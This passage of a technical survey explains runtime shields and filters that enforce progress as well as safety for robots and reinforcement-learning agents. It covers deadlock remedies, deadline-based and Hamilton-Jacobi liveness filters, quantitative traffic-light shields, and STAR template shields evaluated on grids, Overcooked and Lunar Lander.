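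One deliberate remedy is to give one robot priority. The other must then keep the two apart by itself, backing away if necessary. The guarantee against collisions holds only if the yielding robot knows how the other is moving, can react fast enough and has room to retreat. Only the robot with priority is guaranteed to make progress. In the example, the yielding robot backs away until the other parks at its goal, and then has to get around it, which is the same problem as the disc.

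Another remedy adds a sideways push to the nominal command. Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt did this in their 2017 work on barrier functions for robot teams, and Grover and colleagues build on that work. The push doesn't affect safety as long as the shield checks the command after the push is added. But its direction matters, because the robots pass each other if both move to their own right, but still face each other if one moves to its right and the other to its left.

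The push also has to be strong enough. For the disc with λ = 7, a constant push of less than about 1.1 m/s along the edge only moves the stall to a new position. Grover and colleagues rejected added pushes because they do not guarantee that the robots will escape or that the deadlock will not recur.

Replanning gives the robots new routes. In a method Markus Jäger and Bernhard Nebel proposed in 2001, the deadlocked robots' planners look for alternative paths until the deadlock is resolved. The collision guarantee still holds if the shields keep checking every command. Progress depends on whether alternative routes exist and whether the planners find compatible ones. Finding compatible routes usually requires the robots to share information.

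Grover and colleagues instead use the geometry of the deadlock to design a controller that leads the robots out of it. Each robot runs its own controller. The researchers prove that the method resolves the deadlock safely and brings the robots to their goals, and they demonstrate it in simulation with two and three robots, and on real robots.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) computes all the robots' accelerations in a single optimisation problem. The objective balances staying close to the nominal commands against terms that link pairs of robots, so the robots no longer decide separately how much to yield. This requires a system that collects every robot's state and solves the joint problem in each cycle.

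## Shields that enforce progress as well as safety

A safety shield leaves a robot stalled behind an obstacle because stalling breaks no safety rule. Getting the robot to move takes a shield that enforces liveness, the requirement that it eventually make progress. It is hard to decide when such a shield should act. A safety shield can wait until the last moment when failure is still avoidable, but liveness usually sets no such deadline, because a stalled robot can always start moving later.

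*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that any intervention may therefore be premature, because the agent might have reached the goal without help. A shield that interferes only when it has to would postpone interfering forever. The designer can't use a most permissive shield instead, because permissions to wait can't be combined, as noted earlier. The designer therefore has to add something to the requirement, such as an assumption about the agent, a deadline or a penalty for delay.

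### Preserving progress and avoiding dead ends

The most modest aim is to preserve progress that the controller would have made anyway. A safety shield can block such progress by accident. Suppose a controller hands out two resources, and a safety rule requires it to answer certain requests by granting exactly one of them. The controller keeps granting both. A shield that always changes this to "resource 2 only" satisfies the rule, but nobody ever gets resource 1, even though the controller kept offering it.

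In 2017 Bettina Könighofer and colleagues extended the k-stabilising shields described earlier to prevent this. Their algorithm solves a game in which each of the shield's interventions must eventually end. If the controller's outputs satisfy all the specified liveness properties, the corrected outputs must satisfy them too. In the example, the shield could correct the error by granting the two resources in turn. The method only preserves liveness, so if the controller never grants resource 1, the shield does not have to either.

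A stronger shield also blocks every action that would make the goal unreachable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. This shield works like a safety shield, but it also treats any state from which the goal can't be reached as a failure. It never forces the drone to move toward its destination, so it ensures arrival only if the agent keeps trying different actions. One sufficient assumption is that the agent follows an ε-greedy strategy, picking a random action with some small probability ε at every step. If the goal always remains reachable, the agent will then eventually reach it.

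An agent that is guaranteed to reach its goal eventually may still take a very long time. Suppose the agent picks one of four actions at random on 10% of steps, reaching the goal takes ten particular moves in a row, and the agent's deliberate choices never help. The chance of the right move at any step is 2.5%, and the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁶. A half-competent agent would do far better, but the guarantee doesn't depend on competence, so it gives no faster bound. It also no longer holds if the operator turns off random exploration after training, as operators often do.

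### Deadlines

A deadline turns the task into a safety property, as the first section explained, and gives the shield a last moment to intervene, which it would otherwise lack. Researchers often call such a requirement bounded liveness. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a system that must answer every request within five time units.

For a finite model, the designer can compute how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal from each state. The algorithm starts with the set of goal states. On each pass, it adds every state in which some action leads into the set whatever the environment does. If a state is added on the seventh pass, the agent can guarantee reaching the goal from it within seven steps. This set of winning states grows in the same way as the set of dangerous states in the safety game.

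The shield then counts down the remaining steps. If 20 remain, it allows an action only when the agent would need at most 19 steps to reach the goal from any state that could follow. Early on, this permits detours and waiting. As the spare steps run out, the shield allows fewer actions, until only those that bring the agent closer to the goal remain.

Such a shield can wait to intervene until the car can only just meet its deadline. Suppose the car starts at rest 50 m from the wall, accelerates at up to 2 m/s², brakes at up to 5 m/s² and must stop within a metre of the wall within 60 seconds. It needs at least 8.3 seconds to cover 49 m and stop, so the shield can let it stand still for 51.7 seconds. After that, the shield must command full acceleration followed by full braking. If the engine were slightly weaker than in the model, the car would miss the deadline.

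The designer has to choose the deadline, because the original requirement did not contain one. If the deadline is too short, the car cannot meet it from some starting points, and if it is too long, the shield allows unwanted waits.

### Liveness filters for continuous systems

Borquez and colleagues apply the same idea to systems with continuous states. Their liveness filter keeps the system in states from which it can still reach a set of target states by a deadline T. They find these states by computing a Hamilton-Jacobi value function V(x, t), the smallest distance to the target that is guaranteed to be achievable from state x between time t and the deadline. Distance is negative inside the target, so the system can still arrive in time exactly when V is zero or less. This is the reverse of the sign convention for safety. V also depends on time because a state from which the system can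 reach the target in ten seconds may be too far away to reach it in two.

The allowed commands follow from V:

- If V is negative, every command is allowed for the moment.
- If V is zero, only commands that keep it at zero are allowed.
- If V is positive, no command can guarantee arrival.

Borquez and colleagues prove that a system that starts with V at zero or less and always uses allowed commands reaches the target by the deadline. At the deadline no time remains, so V is just the distance to the target, and if that is zero or less, the system has arrived.

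Suppose a robot moves along a line at up to 1 m/s and has 10 seconds to cross a finish line 4 m away. Then V is the remaining distance minus the distance the robot could cover in the remaining time, or 4 − 10 = −6. If the robot stands still, V rises by 1 every second and reaches zero after six seconds. From then on, the robot must drive at full speed to arrive on time.

The three safety filters from the section on projection all have liveness versions. The least restrictive filter switches to the best available controller when V reaches zero, and the smooth least restrictive filter picks the nearest command that keeps V at zero. The blending filter acts earlier by requiring

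dV/dt ≤ −γV.

Since V is negative, this inequality limits how fast the slack can shrink. For the robot, V changes at a rate of 1 minus its speed toward the line. With γ = 0.25, the filter doesn't change the robot's commands for the first two seconds. When V has risen to −2, the filter requires a speed of at least 0.5 m/s toward the line. Even if the robot always moves as slowly as the filter permits, it crosses the line about 0.6 seconds early. Borquez and colleagues prove that some command always satisfies the inequality, under the same conditions as for the safety version.

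### The rocket landing

They tested the filters on the simulated rocket mentioned earlier, which had one second to reach a rectangular region around a landing pad. The rocket's state consisted of its horizontal and vertical position, its tilt and their rates of change. Its nominal controller planned ahead by sampling possible thrusts, balancing the distance to the pad against the effort of getting there. On its own, this controller did not get the rocket to the pad in time.

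The controller derived from V did, but it used the thrusters at full strength throughout, at a very high total cost. The filters lowered this cost. Blending lowered it most, followed by the smooth least restrictive filter and then the least restrictive one. The cost of blending fell as γ rose to about 1, then slowly increased at higher values, because a filter with a high γ lets the rocket drift until it needs a high-cost correction.

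Most of the filtered rockets still ended up just outside the target. Because the simulation advanced in 0.0005-second steps, the filters reacted slightly too late, and a rocket with no margin cannot make up the lost time. Only blending with a low γ avoided this, but it gave up most of the savings. When Borquez and colleagues made the least restrictive filter switch at V = −0.1 instead of zero, the rocket reached the target.

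The test's definition of landing is also loose, because the target set restricts only the rocket's position. A rocket that entered the rectangle sideways at high speed would count as a success.

### Reaching a target without failing on the way

In a reach-avoid problem, the system must reach a target set without first entering the failure set. Enforcing the two requirements separately isn't enough, because the system may be able to meet each one but have no single plan that meets both. Suppose a pit spans the whole width of a corridor, and a robot's goal lies on the far side. The robot can stay safe forever by not moving, so its state is in the safe set. If the pit is ignored, the robot can also drive to the goal, so its state is among those from which the target is reachable.

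The value function therefore has to track both requirements at once. Let g be the safety margin, which is negative exactly on the failure set, and let l be the distance to the target, which is zero or less inside it. With k steps left, the value of a state x is

V_k(x) = max{ −g(x), min{ l(x), min over actions u of V_{k−1}(f(x, u)) } },

where f(x, u) is the next state. With no steps left, V₀ is the larger of −g and l. The task is feasible where V_k is zero or less. The outer maximum makes the value positive in every failure state. Anywhere else, the value is zero or less if the system is already in the target, or if some action leads to a state from which it can finish the task. Kostas Margellos and John Lygeros published a version for continuous time and an adversarial disturbance in 2011. In a finite model, the designer can use the countdown algorithm above and simply never add a failure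 state to the winning set.

A shield built on this value function enforces both safety and progress, so it can reject a safe action that would use up too much time. Borquez and colleagues flew a blimp among obstacles on a reach-avoid task, but their filters enforced only the avoidance and left reaching the goal to the nominal controller.

The guarantee holds only until the system reaches its target. If the target is anywhere within a metre of the wall, at any speed, a car that arrives at 10 m/s satisfies the guarantee and then crashes. The designer should choose a target set in which the system can remain safe, such as the states in which the car is at rest.

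### Putting a price on delay

Many tasks have no natural deadline. A traffic light should eventually turn green for every waiting car, but how soon depends on the traffic. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a shield can instead decide when to intervene by assigning one penalty to violating the requirement and another to interfering. The shield then intervenes when the penalty for waiting is higher.

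Guy Avni and colleagues developed such quantitative shields in 2019. Their shield minimises the long-run average of

λ · (cost of interference) + (1 − λ) · (cost of the system's behaviour),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. In their main experiments, changing the controller's command cost 1, and the behaviour cost was the difference between the number of cars waiting in the north–south direction and the number waiting in the east–west direction. The designer models arriving traffic as random and the controller as an opponent that tries to make the total as high as possible. Solving this game gives a table that lists the best output for every combination of queue lengths and proposed command. If λ is high enough, the shield never interferes, and if it is low, the shield more or less takes over the junction.

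One of the learned controllers in the simulations had too little variety in its training. It controlled the traffic lights well for about half of the test, then got stuck with the main road on red, and traffic in the city stopped. With a shield, the lights kept changing and traffic kept flowing, and the shield altered only 20 commands. It intervened because the queues had built up a high penalty, although it had no explicit rule that every road must eventually get a green light.

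The shields sometimes also reduced waiting times in traffic that the controller had been trained on. But the shield is optimal only for a simplified model of the junction that counts at most six cars in each queue, and the researchers did not prove anything about the simulated city. Minimising a cost is also weaker than imposing a requirement, because a shield that minimises total cost might leave one car waiting on an otherwise empty side road while the main road is busy. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same two kinds of cost and also computes a separate shield for each junction.

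### Templates for progress

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, combine a hard liveness guarantee with an adjustable amount of interference. They describe the 2019 quantitative shields as the closest earlier work, but say these fix the balance in advance and do not use the probabilities a learned policy assigns to its actions. Their shields, STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), shift these probabilities.

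STARs can enforce any ω-regular requirement, meaning any requirement that a finite automaton can check on an infinite run. These include ordinary safety rules as well as requirements such as "keep returning to the charging station forever" and "from some point on, never use the back door". The designer must supply a graph of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

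An algorithm uses the graph and the requirement to compute a strategy template, which consists of three lists of actions. The shield treats the actions on each list differently, using a positive number γ called the enforcement parameter.

| List | Condition on the infinite run | Change to an action's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | The agent never takes them | Set to zero |
| Co-live actions | The agent takes them only finitely often | Reduced by γ for each time the agent has taken the action |
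| Live groups | If the agent keeps returning to the states where a group's actions are available, it keeps taking some action from that group | Raised by γ for each visit to those states since the agent last took an action from the group |

Suppose a warehouse robot keeps passing a junction where one turn leads to its charger. That turn forms a live group. The template lets the robot turn on any visit, as long as it does not pass the junction forever without turning. One template therefore covers infinitely many acceptable strategies. It also lets the shield track a requirement about the infinite future by counting only how often the robot has passed the junction since it last turned.

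After these changes, the numbers no longer add up to 1, so the shield sets any negative ones to zero and divides the rest by their sum. It then removes every action whose share is at or below a cut-off θ and rescales what remains. The cut-off makes it certain, rather than just increasingly likely, that the robot will eventually take its turn. Without it, the robot could in principle miss its turn forever, although the probability of this might be zero.

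### The turn to the charger

Suppose the learned policy turns toward the charger with probability 0.05 and drives on with probability 0.95, and θ is 0.2. After n missed visits, the share of driving on is

0.95 / (1 + γn).

It falls to 0.2 or below once γn is at least 3.75, so the shield removes the alternative after 38 missed visits at γ = 0.1 and after 4 at γ = 1.

| Missed visits so far | Probability of turning, γ = 0.1 | Probability of turning, γ = 1 |
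|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 53% |
| 2 | 21% | 68% |
| 3 | 27% | 76% |
| 4 | 32% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | – |
| 37 | 80% | – |
| 38 | 100% | – |

The zeros at the top appear because the cut-off also applies to the required action. As long as turning has a share of 0.2 or less, the shield removes the action it is meant to promote. A smaller θ would avoid this, but turning would take longer to become certain. With θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the shield would remove the alternative only after 940 missed visits. A large θ can also be a problem when there are many actions. If six actions are equally likely, each has a share of about 0.17, and a cut-off of 0.2 would remove them all.

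The worst case of 38 visits would practically never occur. At γ = 0.1, the robot has a 98% chance of turning by its tenth visit, and on average it turns once every 5.3 visits. At γ = 1 the average is 2.7, and without a shield it is 20. After each turn the counter resets to zero, and the robot returns to its learned behavior until the misses build up again.

The counter for a co-live action never resets. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, if an action and its only alternative each have a probability of 0.5, the shield permanently removes the action after the agent has taken it four times.

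### What the theorems guarantee

Anand and colleagues assume that the learned policy gives every available action a positive probability. A designer can arrange this by adding a small amount to each probability. The starting state must also lie in the winning region, which contains the states from which some policy can meet the requirement. They then prove five results:

- Correctness: for every positive γ and θ, the shielded policy obeys the template, so it meets the requirement. Depending on which kind of template the designer computes, it does so in every possible run or with probability 1.
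- Little interference at first: for any fixed number of steps, suitable values of γ and θ ensure that no acceptable history of that length becomes less likely by more than a chosen ε. A history is acceptable if some continuation of it would meet the requirement.
- Little interference on average: if the template contains only live groups, suitable values keep the expected long-run average change to the policy's probabilities below any chosen ε.
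- Little loss of reward: if the winning region contains every state, suitable values keep the discounted reward within ε of the unshielded policy's. The same holds for the long-run average reward if, in addition, the whole system is a "good end component". Roughly, this means that the agent can keep moving among all the states forever and meets the requirement by doing so.
- Frequent visits: under the same conditions, and if the template guarantees the requirement in every run, suitable values make the agent visit the required states at any chosen frequency up to once per |Q| steps on average, where |Q| is the number of states.

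Even with the fourth result, enforcing progress can reduce reward. If the charger is far from where the robot earns its reward, the robot can keep its average reward high only by visiting the charger rarely, which means a small γ. The fifth result may need a large γ. A designer can get either nearly the original reward or frequent visits, but the theorems do not guarantee both with the same settings.

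In a good end component, a policy that gives every action a positive probability meets the requirement with probability 1 even without a shield. But as with the ε-greedy agent, the required visits may be extremely rare. A STAR adds control over how often they happen.

The operator can change γ while the system runs, for example raising it when the robot's battery is low. Merging templates for several requirements also lets the operator add a goal without retraining the policy, as long as the current state lies in the winning region of the combined goals. If a motor fails permanently, the shield marks the actions that need it as unsafe, and the algorithm resolves any conflicts this creates.

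### Grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

In their first experiment, Anand and colleagues generated 383 square grids, 5 to 13 cells wide, with walls, rewards and a region that the robot had to keep visiting. They measured the trade-off between collecting reward and visiting the region. The robot's policy maximised its average reward and ignored the region, which was close to the rewards in 194 grids and far from them in 189. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

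As γ rose from 0.001 to 1, the robot visited the region more often and collected less reward. Both changes were steeper when the region was far away, since each visit then required a longer trip. As a baseline, the researchers made the policy more random without steering it anywhere. At a similar reward, the baseline visited the region much less often, and its visits stayed very low however random it became. The researchers could not compare STARs with the 2019 quantitative shields because their software was not publicly available.

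The second experiment tested how large a model the algorithm can handle. It used Overcooked-AI, a video game for studying cooperation in which two agents prepare soups in a small kitchen. The shield had to ensure that the agents kept producing soups that met additional recipe requirements. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield for the largest took about an hour, but the designer has to do this only once, before the agents start.

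The third experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight continuous state variables. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to touch down safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at random and used shields to steer the craft onto it. The shields relied on a deliberately crude model that divided the lander's position into a 60 by 60 grid and assumed that each thruster command moves the craft one cell in the corresponding direction, ignoring speed, tilt and momentum. The simulated craft often moves differently, so the correctness theorem does not cover this experiment.

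Each version flew from 200 random starts. The safety shield only kept the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, while the STAR also steered it toward the pad.

| Version | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STAR | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield tripled the share of landings on the pad by ruling out other landing sites, but the landings took longer because nothing steered the craft toward the pad. The STAR's 87% depends on a well-chosen γ, and the step counts aren't directly comparable because each version landed from different starts, but the difference between 31% and 87% is far too large to be due to chance. A rough map of the goal's location was enough to get most of the landers there while the learned policy controlled the flight.
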